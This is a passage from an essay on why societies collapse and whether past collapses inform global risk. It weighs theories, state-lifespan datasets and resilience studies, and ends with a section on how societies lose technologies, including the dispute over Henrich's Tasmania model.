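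Diamond's other famous case is Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, where he thought the islanders destroyed their forests and then descended into hunger and war. Wismayer writes that later research has debunked this account, and ancient DNA shows no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. Kemp objects more broadly that such theories rest on a few dramatic cases, often islands, that are poor guides to the modern world. An island has few neighbours to trade with and nowhere to send its people, so environmental damage probably matters more there than on a continent.

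### When trading partners fail

Trade lets each place specialise, which makes everyone richer but also dependent on one another. If one partner fails, the others lose a supplier and a customer. Their rulers then have less revenue to pay soldiers and are easier to overthrow, so the failure can spread to places the original disaster never reached.

Bronze shows how this could happen. It is mostly copper with some tin, and few places had both. A ship that sank off Uluburun, on the southern coast of Turkey, in the late fourteenth century BC carried about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, roughly the proportions needed for bronze. Much of the region's copper came from Cyprus, and some of its tin from Central Asia. A war anywhere along these routes could therefore leave a king in Greece short of metal for weapons.

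Trade also helps societies survive. During a famine in the late thirteenth century BC, Egypt shipped grain to the Hittites, who ruled most of what is now Turkey. A society with many trading partners can cope well when one of them has a bad year, but is in much more trouble when they all have one at the same time. The theory that collapse spreads through trade also needs another cause to explain why the first partner failed.

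### Extraction and inequality

Kemp calls societies that rest on domination "Goliaths". He thinks they grow where rulers can easily seize and store resources such as grain, a small group can monopolise weapons, and the land is hard to leave. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that power tends to produce more power, so societies that begin fairly equal become less equal.

In Kemp's account, rulers then take more from everyone else and compete with one another through monuments and wars. Neighbouring states arm themselves in response, which leaves less for food and roads. Hierarchies also favour people who crave power. In the taz interview *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, he estimates that 3 to 21 percent of people in parliaments and boardrooms meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, compared with about 1 percent of people overall, though he says the figures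 vary. Eventually there is a shock, such as a rebellion or a drought, and the rulers handle it badly because their priority is to stay in power.

One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement of closely packed houses that arose in southern Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For about a thousand years, the houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes began to diverge. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries. People abandoned the site within a few more centuries.

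Inequality came first here, but that does not show it was the cause. Fields wear out and diseases accumulate as a settlement ages, and either could have driven people away. Inequality also does not always keep growing until a society collapses. At Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, people tore down a temple associated with a ruling priesthood and put the city's wealth into urban renewal. Oligarchs later regained power, and the city eventually burned.

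Lawson and Oak built a mathematical model that shows how growing inequality could cause a sudden collapse. Factions put their resources into a common pool and receive shares according to their influence. The strong gain influence over time, so the weak receive less and less. A faction can escape this unequal sharing by rebelling, but it suffers losses when it does.

Suppose a rebel faction would end up with 98 units of wealth, and each rebellion costs every loyal faction one unit. Three weak factions are receiving 97, 98.5 and 99.2 units. The poorest rebels at once, which leaves the second with 97.5, so it rebels too. The third drops to 97.2 and follows. If the second and third had been receiving 99.5 and 100, they would have stayed loyal and the rebellion would not have spread. A state can therefore survive a small revolt in one century and collapse after the same kind of revolt in another.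 The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak offer historical examples that resemble this pattern but no statistical test. They also assume that inequality grows, so the model is not evidence that real states become more unequal.

### The Late Bronze Age collapse

In the thirteenth century BC, the kings of Egypt, the Hittites and their neighbours wrote to one another, exchanged gifts and traded metals. By the middle of the next century, much of this world had collapsed. The Hittite Empire had broken up, and its capital, Hattusa, was empty. Attackers had burned Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast, and nobody rebuilt it. The Greek palaces had fallen, and writing disappeared from Greece with them.

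Other places survived. Egypt fought off the attackers, though it later lost its possessions in Canaan. Assyria held on in northern Mesopotamia. A branch of the Hittite royal family continued to rule at Carchemish, on the Euphrates. The Phoenician ports of Tyre and Sidon, down the coast from Ugarit, later built trading networks across the Mediterranean.

Egyptian inscriptions blame invaders whom modern historians call the Sea Peoples. Kemp doubts that they were a unified force. Observador's *Uma versão enganadora da história da humanidade. Parte 3*, a hostile Portuguese review of his book, quotes his description of them as migrants and refugees escaping drought, war, oppression and economic hardship. The review concedes that respected historians share this view. If this view is right, the Sea Peoples were partly a result of the collapse, and why they moved still needs explaining.

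Tainter's theory fits the Greek palaces, whose scribes recorded flocks, rations and bronze in great detail. If this administration had come to use more resources than it was worth, that would help explain why the Greeks did not restore it. But Egypt also had a large bureaucracy, and it survived. Kemp's theory faces a similar problem, because Egyptian society was also extremely unequal.

Structural-demographic theory fits some of what happened among the Hittites. In the thirteenth century BC, a king's uncle seized the throne, and a rival branch of the royal family held power in the south of the empire. This looks like a surplus of princes, but nobody has reliable figures for wages or the size of the elite. A quarrel in one dynasty also does not explain why palaces fell in Greece.

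Environmental stress better explains the wide reach of the Late Bronze Age collapse. Tree rings from central Turkey show an exceptionally severe drought from about 1198 to 1196 BC, and the Hittite court wrote that a shipment of grain was a matter of life and death. Egypt may have been safer because its farms depended on the Nile, which is fed by rain far to the south. But drought alone does not easily explain why Ugarit was destroyed while the Phoenician ports on the same coast largely survived.

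The trade theory explains why societies far apart failed at around the same time. It does not easily explain why the Phoenicians, who relied on trade as much as anyone, did well afterwards. Perhaps they gained from the loss of their competitors.

Since no single theory covers every case, the archaeologist Eric Cline argues that several disasters struck around the same time, including drought, earthquakes and invasions. This fits the evidence, but it can make the collapse look like a freak accident. If four unrelated disasters each struck in one decade out of ten, all four would strike together in only one decade out of 10,000. More likely, some of them caused others, as when drought leads to hunger, and hunger to migration and war.

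Historians who agree about the ruins can still disagree about why a society collapsed. Knowing the order of events would help, but archaeologists can often date a ruin only to within a few decades, so they may be unable to tell whether a city burned before or after its trade declined. A layer of ash may also look much the same whether invaders, rebels or an earthquake started the fire.

### Collapse or transformation

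Some scholars question whether these societies collapsed at all. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, responds to Diamond's books. It argues that the societies he presents as failures mostly changed their political form, moved or adapted, while their people and traditions continued. It includes photographs of living descendants to show this continuity.

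In the ninth century, kings disappeared from many Maya cities in the southern lowlands and most of the inhabitants eventually left, yet millions of people speak Mayan languages today. In Greece, both language and religion survived the collapse. The Mycenaean palace tablets are in an early form of Greek and name gods, including Zeus and Poseidon, whom the Greeks were still worshipping a thousand years later.

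This is a good reason not to say that the Maya or the Greeks vanished, but a weaker reason to stop using the word "collapse", because a language can survive while most of the people who speak it die or move away. In Greece the population declined sharply after the palaces fell, though archaeologists disagree about how far. Tainter, reviewing the book, admired the attempt to correct popular errors but thought that some contributors had accepted Diamond's idea that societies choose to succeed or fail. The two sides often describe the same events and differ over whether to stress the institutions that ended or the people who carried on.

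### Whether ordinary people were better off

Kemp goes further and argues that collapse has often been good for most people, because it freed them from taxes, forced labour and war. He points out that the surviving laments mostly reflect the views of elites. One Egyptian text, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, is famous for its descriptions of chaos and cannibalism, but Kemp says that complaints about poor people becoming rich take up more of the text.

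His best physical evidence is height, which reflects diet and disease in childhood. According to Wismayer, people in the lands that Rome would conquer had been growing taller, but the gains stalled as the empire expanded. By the end of the western empire, they were eight centimetres shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. They started to grow taller again only after Rome declined.

This is evidence that Roman rule was bad for people's health, but the eight centimetres are a gap between actual heights and a projection, and nobody knows whether the earlier trend would have lasted. Skeletons from after a collapse also come from the survivors and their descendants. If half of a village dies and the survivors inherit twice as much land, the next generation may well be taller, but that does not mean the disaster was good for the village. The same applies to the Black Death, which killed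 as much as half of Europe's population and reduced inequality among the survivors.

For a modern case, Kemp cites Somalia after its government fell in 1991. From memory, he told Wismayer that over the following decade maternal mortality fell by 30 percent, overall mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent. But a famine in the early 1990s killed a great many Somalis, and the old regime spent its last years fighting a civil war, so those years are a low standard for comparison. A better test would compare Somalia with similar countries that kept their governments.

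Kemp argues that the fall of the palaces in Greece levelled wealth and made room for the assemblies and laws that led to Athenian democracy. Observador objects that about six centuries separate the two, and that democracy coming after the fall does not make it a consequence. The palaces may well have had to fall before democracy could develop, but that would not show that the people who lived through their fall were better off.

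Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Observador's *Uma versão enganadora da história da humanidade. Parte 4* quotes Kemp's definition of collapse, which includes a large loss of hierarchy. Under that definition, greater equality is partly what collapse means, so it cannot also count as a finding about the effects of collapse. Health and survival are fairer tests because the definition does not specify how they change. The abstract of Kemp's lecture, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk*, describes past collapses as usually good for most people but warns that this is set to change.

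### What would tell the theories apart

Each theory implies that certain signs should appear before a collapse, and each would be in trouble if the record showed something else.

| Explanation | What should come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complexity | Spending on officials and armies rises while the results get worse | Collapse while new offices and armies were still paying for themselves |
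| Surplus elites | Wages fall, rivals for high office multiply, and the state runs into debt | Collapse with a united elite and a full treasury |
| Environmental damage | Harvests fall, most of all in the places that later collapse | Neighbours with equally poor harvests usually survive |
| Failure of trade | Imports dry up before cities fall, and dependent places fall first | Self-sufficient places fall first |
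| Extraction and inequality | Gaps widen between rich and poor houses, graves and diets | Equal societies collapse as often as unequal ones |

Tainter, Turchin and Kemp would all expect taxes to rise before a collapse, so tax records alone are not enough to choose between their explanations. It would help to know how the money was spent. If a kingdom doubled its taxes to build longer walls and was no safer for it, Tainter's account would fit best. Spending on salaries to keep restless nobles loyal would favour Turchin's, and spending on palaces and royal tombs would favour Kemp's.

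What people did after a collapse is also evidence of its cause. If the state had become a burden, we would expect farmers to have stayed on good land and carried on without it. If the soil or rain had failed, we would expect them to have left, and the land to have stayed empty until conditions improved.

Above all, a fair test of these explanations must include societies that did not collapse. Çatalhöyük became more unequal before its people left, but that would be weak evidence that inequality was the cause if most settlements of its age became just as unequal and survived.

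## What historical data show about collapse, and how far they apply today

To compare societies that collapsed with societies that did not, researchers need long lists of both, described in the same way. Two databases, Seshat and MOROS, partly provide these, and researchers have used them to ask whether states grow more fragile as they age. Other studies follow one region's population or building activity over centuries and measure how well it recovered from bad years.

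### What the databases record

Peter Turchin and his colleagues started the Seshat Global History Databank in 2011. Research assistants answer a standard set of questions about each polity (any independent political unit, from a chiefdom to an empire), such as how many levels of administration it had and whether it used writing. Historians and archaeologists then check the answers. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, the databank is meant for testing models across many cultures instead of on single cases.

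The Seshat database was not designed to record how states end. Some of its entries are cultural periods that archaeologists distinguish by changes in the objects people left behind, so such an entry may end simply because pottery styles changed.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) explains how Kemp and Oscar Rousham compiled the database behind *Goliath's Curse*. They merged three older surveys of empires, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires, and a list of states since 1815, then removed the duplicates and added 22 entries, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. The dataset runs from about 3100 BC to 2021. It includes only states that ruled continuously over more than one city, through institutions that did not depend on one ruler's charisma.

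Kemp left out 30 polities, including the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, because their dates were too uncertain or they may not have been states. His dataset of state lifespans, which he believes is the largest, therefore omits several of the most famous cases in the debate about collapse.

Kemp dated endings using the dates that historians generally accept, and recorded the earliest and latest credible dates where they disagree. An ending in MOROS can be the ruin of a whole society, a coup or a change of constitution. Rome's change from republic to empire would count. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The Centre warns that MOROS does not yet separate collapses from milder endings.

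These choices can change a state's recorded lifespan by centuries. The Han dynasty ruled China from 202 BC to AD 220, except for about fifteen years in the middle when a usurper held the throne. Historians who treat the usurper as an ending get two dynasties of roughly 200 years each. Under the stricter rule, the Han counts as one state that lasted more than 400 years, because China never lost its independence.

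### Whether states become more fragile with age

Doctors use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and engineers use it to study when machines fail. Researchers can also apply it to states. They estimate the hazard rate at each age by taking the states that lasted to that age and calculating what share ended in the following year.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.35 percent a year, whatever a state's age. Half of all states will then have ended after about 198 years, because 0.9965¹⁹⁸ is roughly one half. For a state that has already lasted three centuries, the median remaining lifespan is also about 198 years. Lifespans of this kind follow an exponential distribution.

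Now suppose that states age, with a hazard rate that climbs steadily from 0.1 percent a year to 0.6 percent over two centuries and then stays there. The median lifespan is 199 years, almost the same as before, but the two patterns differ for young and very old states.

| Years since founding | Still standing, constant hazard | Still standing, ageing states |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 70% | 80% |
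| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 15% |

A typical lifespan of about 200 years is therefore no evidence that states become more likely to end as they get older. To test this, researchers have to look at how many states end young and how many last a very long time.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that empires did not become more likely to collapse as they aged. He studied 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600, which lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution well, which implies a constant risk of collapse, but the fit is poor among the shortest ones. A constant risk with that average would predict that about eight empires lasted less than 50 years. The list printed in Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution* has only one, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, at about 30 years. Either young empires were safer than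 the curve implies, or historians seldom list an empire that fell within a generation.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Kemp co-authored, reached the opposite conclusion with a larger sample. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then stabilised. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the study used 324 states from MOROS and 291 polities from Seshat, and that the two sets gave similar results. Washington State University notes that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, while the levelling-off in risk for states lets a few last far longer than most.

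Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. Among 41 states, the two patterns in the table predict about seven and about three endings in the first 50 years, a difference that chance could easily obscure. Among 324 states, they predict 52 and 25, a difference that chance is less likely to obscure.

But a larger sample does not help if it leaves out short-lived states. If historians had forgotten half of the states that ended within 50 years, the risk of ending in those years would look about half its true size, and states would seem to grow more fragile with age even if they did not. Such gaps could explain the low risk in the first few decades. They explain less convincingly why the risk kept rising into the second century, because a state that lasted a hundred years usually left some trace.

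The question is still open, because Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, again found a constant hazard, this time among 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.34 percent a year. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with the same average, and a standard statistical test showed no significant departure from that distribution. However, Ciliberti took the average from the same lifespans he was testing, which makes the test easier to pass, and he acknowledges that passing it does not prove the lifespans are exponential.

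Unlike Arbesman's list, his includes the Third Reich, which lasted only a few years, and treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire that lasted more than a millennium. Arbesman's list counts them separately, at about 400 and 350 years. Adding very short or very long lifespans moves the data closer to the constant-hazard pattern.

*Cliophysics*, a study of African countries, found a third pattern in some of them: the failure rate is high in a new polity, falls, and later rises again. The study concerns changes of political system, which are more common than the end of a state, so it does not directly contradict the 2023 result, but it is a reason to doubt that younger governments are always less likely to fail.

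The evidence probably favours the view that premodern states became more fragile over their first two centuries, but this depends on which states are included. Even if that view is right, it doesn't identify the cause, since rising costs, surplus elites, damaged land and growing inequality could all build up over that time. The risk may also stop rising after two centuries because the most fragile states have already ended and those that remain are sturdier on average, even though each of them is still getting weaker.

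Neither pattern means that an old country is overdue to collapse. In the ageing example above, a state that had reached its 250th year would still have a median of about 115 years left.

Ciliberti also tested whether empires shrink before they end, by counting how many modern countries each one covered over time. On average, an empire was about as large in its last years as it had been over its whole life, so its size would have given little warning that it was about to end. Empires that lasted less than three centuries showed no decline in size, while longer-lived ones shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence.

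### Early-warning signs among the Pueblo societies

A better warning might come from how quickly a society recovers from small shocks. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a sudden change, a pattern called critical slowing down. Suppose a drought cuts building activity to 100 units below normal. A resilient society might make up half of the remaining shortfall each year, leaving it 50 units below normal after one year and 25 after two. A fragile society that makes up only a tenth each year would still be 90 units below normal after one year and 81 after two.

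One sign of this is that each year resembles the year before more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. Another is that the swings grow, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. If both societies in the example faced the same random shocks every year, the swings in the fragile one would be about twice as large.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for these signs among the maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States. Tree rings in the beams of their buildings often show the exact year the tree was felled, which gives a yearly record of construction over eight centuries. The record covers five transformations between about AD 500 and 1300. Construction fell sharply in all five, and most also brought new kinds of settlement, architecture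 and pottery.

The researchers removed the long-term trend from the number of trees felled each year, then measured autocorrelation and the size of the swings in a 60-year window moving through each period. Both rose before four of the five transformations. To test whether this was chance, the researchers generated 1,000 randomised versions of each series with the same overall rhythm. Increases in autocorrelation as strong as the real ones would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand.

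Separate tree-ring records, which reflect local temperature and rainfall, show roughly how much of the region was suitable for growing maize each year. Spells of poor growing conditions occurred throughout the eight centuries, and several severe ones did not lead to a transformation. Other evidence shows that violence increased towards the end of three of the periods. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that discontent had usually been building for decades before a transformation, so a drought people might once have endured could make them abandon their way of life.

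The exception was the most dramatic event, in the late thirteenth century, when the last farmers left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet, and moved south and south-east. The climate worsened severely at the time, but neither warning sign rose steadily. The record for this last period covers only about 60 years, so noise may have hidden the signal. If it did not, Scheffer and colleagues suggest, the departure had mainly external causes.

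The study is good evidence that these societies were losing resilience, but it did not test whether anyone could have predicted the changes. The researchers picked the start of each decline by eye and examined the years leading up to it. A forecaster would also need to know how often the same signs appear when no transformation follows, which the study does not measure. The transformations were not necessarily disasters for the population, and descendants of these farmers still live in Pueblo communities.

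### What population records add

Most ancient societies left no yearly record, so archaeologists often estimate population from radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal, seeds and bones, so a century with few dated remains probably had fewer people. In a 2024 study in Nature, Philip Riris and colleagues used such records to compare populations around the world over the past 30,000 years. For each downturn, they measured how well the population resisted decline and how well it recovered.

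Populations that had suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. Farming and herding societies were more vulnerable to downturns, but also more resilient overall. People who had lived through repeated crises may have stored more food, spread their fields more widely, or kept up ties with neighbours who could help.

Riris and colleagues studied populations, which can outlast many governments, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with the idea that societies weaken with age. Farmers may learn to store more grain from the same famine that brings down a dynasty. The finding may also reflect survivorship bias. A population can have a long history of downturns only if it recovered from the earlier ones, so those with the most experience of disaster may have been tougher from the start.

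Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, asked how much a society's size protects it. In a large population, chance variation in births and deaths should largely average out. If each person's fate were independent of everyone else's, the yearly growth rate of a group 16 times as large would vary only a quarter as much.

Hamilton and Walker tested how population size affects fluctuations, using censuses of 228 Indigenous groups in Brazil taken between 1749 and 2023. If people's fates were independent, a group 16 times as large would vary a quarter as much in proportion to its size. It varied about half as much, probably because neighbours share food, land and infections, so they tend to prosper or die together. By Hamilton and Walker's calculation, a community of 400 fluctuates as if it contained only about 20 independent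 people. If a theory that assumes independence put the smallest population likely to survive at 100, the real figure might be nearer 10,000.

Census errors could explain part of this result. If officials miscounted every group by around 10 percent, large groups would seem to vary more than they did, since percentage errors do not shrink as a group grows. The typical group also had only about 500 people. Hamilton and Walker argue that shared crops, markets and central institutions synchronise large societies in the same way, but they did not measure any such societies. They also define collapse more narrowly than the historians do, as a population so reduced that it is unlikely to recover.

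### Whether past collapses are a fit guide to a global one

Every ending in these datasets was local or regional. When the western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople remained the capital of an eastern empire for most of the next thousand years. In many other cases, farmers stayed and paid their taxes to a new ruler. States can therefore fail often even when the risk to humanity is very low.

The risk of global collapse comes almost entirely from causes that strike many countries together, so it can't be calculated from the lifespans of separate states. Suppose the world has ten great powers, each with a 0.35 percent chance of ending in any year, or about 3.4 percent within a decade. If their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would end in the same decade would be about two in a quadrillion. That figure understates the risk, because a nuclear war could destroy several of them in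 a day.

Some researchers think the historical record understates today's risk of collapse. Kemp and his co-authors, quoted in Resilience, argue that instability in a superpower such as the United States could spread from one country to the next, and that the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 showed how connections can amplify a shock. When the bronze trade failed, a Greek farmer could still grow barley without imported tin, but many farmers today depend on fuel, fertiliser and machine parts from other continents. Most people in rich countries don't farm and rely on others for their food.

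No past collapse is a model for the danger that nuclear weapons add. A collapsing ancient empire could burn only the cities its soldiers could reach, but a government with nuclear missiles could destroy cities on another continent within an hour. Smoke from the burning cities might also cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war.

Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised states for thousands of years. The warning is reasonable, but those mechanisms may be weaker now because modern societies have defences that earlier ones lacked.

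The world today is wealthier than premodern states were. Most people in those states farmed, and a failed harvest could mean hunger within months. The world now grows far more food than people need to survive, and feeds much of it to animals. Science has also advanced. Doctors in the fourteenth century did not know what caused the Black Death, while in 2020 researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus within weeks of the first reported cases and had effective vaccines before the end of the year. There is also more redundancy today. Many countries can produce grain, steel and medicines, and copies of most technical knowledge exist on every inhabited continent.

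Covid-19 also supports this side of the argument. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, but by 2021 it was above its 2019 level. The Soviet Union is a useful modern case because it was a nuclear superpower when it broke up in 1991. The breakup did great harm, and the life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years in the early 1990s. Yet the power stations and schools kept running, and the successor states brought the nuclear weapons under Russian control without a war. This is only one case, and different leaders might have handled the breakup much worse.

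Both sides can be right, because wealth and redundancy help most when a disaster leaves much of the world intact. Spare Canadian grain can feed a country whose harvest has failed, as long as the ports still work and Canada has not lost its own harvest. Anyone judging by past collapses would therefore probably overestimate how often a drought or a disputed succession would bring down a modern society. They would also be likely to underestimate how far the damage would spread if a war disabled several of the largest economies at once, and this second error matters more for the risk of a global collapse.

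### What the data cannot measure

Global collapse has never happened, so its frequency cannot be measured. Its absence does set an upper limit on the risk, but the limit depends on which years are counted. If the risk had been constant for 5,000 years, a value above about 0.06 percent a year would be hard to believe, because the chance of getting through the whole period without a collapse would have been less than 5 percent. For most of that time, though, no war could have reached every inhabited continent. Counting only the eighty or so years since 1945, the same reasoning rules out only risks above about 3.7 percent a year. That limit is some sixty times higher, and the historical record does not determine which period to use.

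There is also no example of societies recovering without outside help after every advanced society in the world had failed. The speed of past regional recoveries may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the whole world would recover.

Even for regional collapses, the largest dataset, MOROS, lacks the most important facts. It records when each state began and ended, but not how many people died when it ended or how much trade and administration survived. Kemp hopes to add the causes and consequences of each ending. Until he does, a hazard rate of around 0.35 percent a year is best read as a rough upper limit on how often the states in these lists collapsed. If only a quarter of the endings were true collapses, the rate would be about 0.09 percent a year, or one collapse for every 1,100 years that a state existed. MOROS also has no data on tools or skills, so it cannot show how often the end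 of a state led to the loss of a technology.

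## How societies lose technology they once had

The evidence on how societies lose tools and skills comes from individual cases. A technique can disappear because too few people practise it, the people or institutions that paid for it are gone, a material runs out, or a society decides to give it up. One cause often leads to another. A potter without customers takes no apprentices, so if someone wants pots after he dies, there is nobody to hire.

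The death of the last practitioner matters because much skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and written instructions do not fully convey. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had built a working one from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

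### Lost customers and lost materials

The Mycenaean palaces of Greece kept their accounts in Linear B, a script with about ninety signs for syllables and others for goods such as sheep and oil. Nearly all the surviving texts are administrative records on clay. Scholars have identified perhaps a hundred scribes at Knossos and a few dozen at Pylos by their handwriting. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, nobody needed the accounts, so the scribes had no reason to train successors. The Greeks then seem to have gone without writing for about four centuries.

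On Cyprus, people kept using a related script through the same period. They had written on a wider range of objects, which may be why the skill did not depend on one employer. The Greeks may also have written on wood or skins that have since rotted, so it is not certain that only the palaces used writing.

The losses in Roman Britain reached ordinary households. In the fourth century, large workshops sold wheel-made pottery across much of the province. Soon after 400 the empire stopped sending coins to pay its soldiers and officials, and within a few decades the big potteries had closed. For well over two centuries, most potters in what is now England worked without a wheel. Building in mortared stone also stopped. When the abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Monkwearmouth in the 670s, he had to bring masons and glassmakers from Gaul.

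The potteries failed even though people still needed pots, because mass production depends on volume. Suppose a workshop must sell 10,000 pots a year to cover its costs, and the army and the towns buy half of them. If those buyers disappear, the workshop closes, and the farmers who bought the other half lose their supplier.

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that material life in post-Roman Britain sank below the level of the pre-Roman Iron Age. Some archaeologists think the decline was slower. Archaeologists date late Roman pottery partly by the coins found with it, and since few new coins arrived after about 400, they could easily mistake a pot from 430 for one from 400. Some trade also continued in the west, where Tintagel in Cornwall was still receiving Mediterranean wine jars and tableware around AD 500.

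A craft can also fail while it still has skilled workers and willing buyers. Smiths in the Middle East forged blades with a rippled pattern, known as Damascus steel, from ingots of Indian steel, but they had stopped by the nineteenth century. The metallurgist John Verhoeven, who helped recreate the blades, argued that the pattern depended on traces of elements such as vanadium in ore from particular places. If he is right, a smith could have followed every step correctly and still failed once the ore changed, with no way to find out why. Falling demand for swords is another possible explanation.

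### Too few people to learn from

Tasmania is the usual example of a society with too few practitioners. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut its people off from mainland Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

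Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians once had some of the missing skills. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Henrich built a model to explain how people could lose useful skills while trying their best to keep them.

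In the model, N people learn a skill such as making nets, and each tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of the expert by α. Results vary, with a spread of β, because learners make different mistakes and discoveries. A few end up better than the expert, and the next generation copies the best of them.

The expert's lead over the average person is about β ln N, because the best of a large group is likely to be further ahead than the best of a small one. Copying then loses α − 0.577β on average. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the lopsided curve Henrich uses for the learners' results, in which the average is a little above the most common result. Taking the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

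−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

With α/β = 7, the threshold is about 616 learners. A larger group becomes more skilled with each generation, while a smaller one loses skill even though everyone copies its most skilled member. Each extra unit of α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so it rises to about 1,670 learners at a ratio of 8 and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9.

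If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from slow improvement to decline, while one with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared, and why lost skills did not return. Someone might reinvent a good fish-hook, but with so few learners the technique would soon deteriorate again.

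Henrich puts the number of Tasmanian learners at roughly 800 to 1,000, based on an estimated population of 4,000. He rejects the idea that the climate made the missing tools useless, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn bark canoes. The Fuegians were also in contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little such contact, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

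### The dispute over Henrich's model

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) first objects to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. It cites studies suggesting that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or only the most common method, population size did not affect skill in the way Henrich described.

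In 2004, Henrich had considered people learning partly from the expert and partly from their parents. If a fraction p of learning is from the expert, his formula for the change in skill is multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold is still 616. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the link disappears only if people never look beyond their parents for someone better. They point out that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

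The reply is convincing here, although Henrich's calculation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If copying a parent loses as much skill as copying the expert, and half of all learners copy their parents, the threshold could be up to twice as high. How skill is distributed seems to matter less. Krist Vaesen's own earlier simulations, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), still produced losses when skill followed an ordinary bell curve, though the risk was somewhat lower.

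Another objection is that Henrich's formula does not predict what people will do when their skill declines. Suppose a group's nets catch 90 fish a day where they used to catch 100. Henrich assumes that the group will eventually switch to something simpler, but it could also practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch.

The most damaging criticism is about Tasmania itself. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only tools that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. The model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, but long after Tasmanians gave up bone points, they were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude.

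Other supposed losses are uncertain too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but some of the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. The archaeologist Rhys Jones also claimed that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, but Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* notes that Jones had no archaeological evidence for this. Henrich allows that the Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on it.

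Comparisons of many societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two supported a link between population size and complex tools. One objection in the reply is that several of the negative studies counted the people in each group, while the theory concerns the people who share knowledge. A band of 500 that regularly meets nine others of the same size may have 5,000 people to learn from. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because contact between groups is difficult to measure.

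Laboratory experiments suggest that extra people help only if learners can pick out the best example to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes, most of them after studying earlier students' planes. Students who studied one earlier plane passed on improvements, and after eight rounds the planes flew about 1.2 metres further. Students who had to study two or four planes made no clear progress, perhaps because they could not remember so much. In some earlier experiments, where participants could look only at the most successful example, larger groups did better.

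Isolation probably makes difficult crafts harder to keep, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this. The figure 616 is only an illustration, because α and β are unknown for all the crafts in dispute.

### Giving up a technology on purpose

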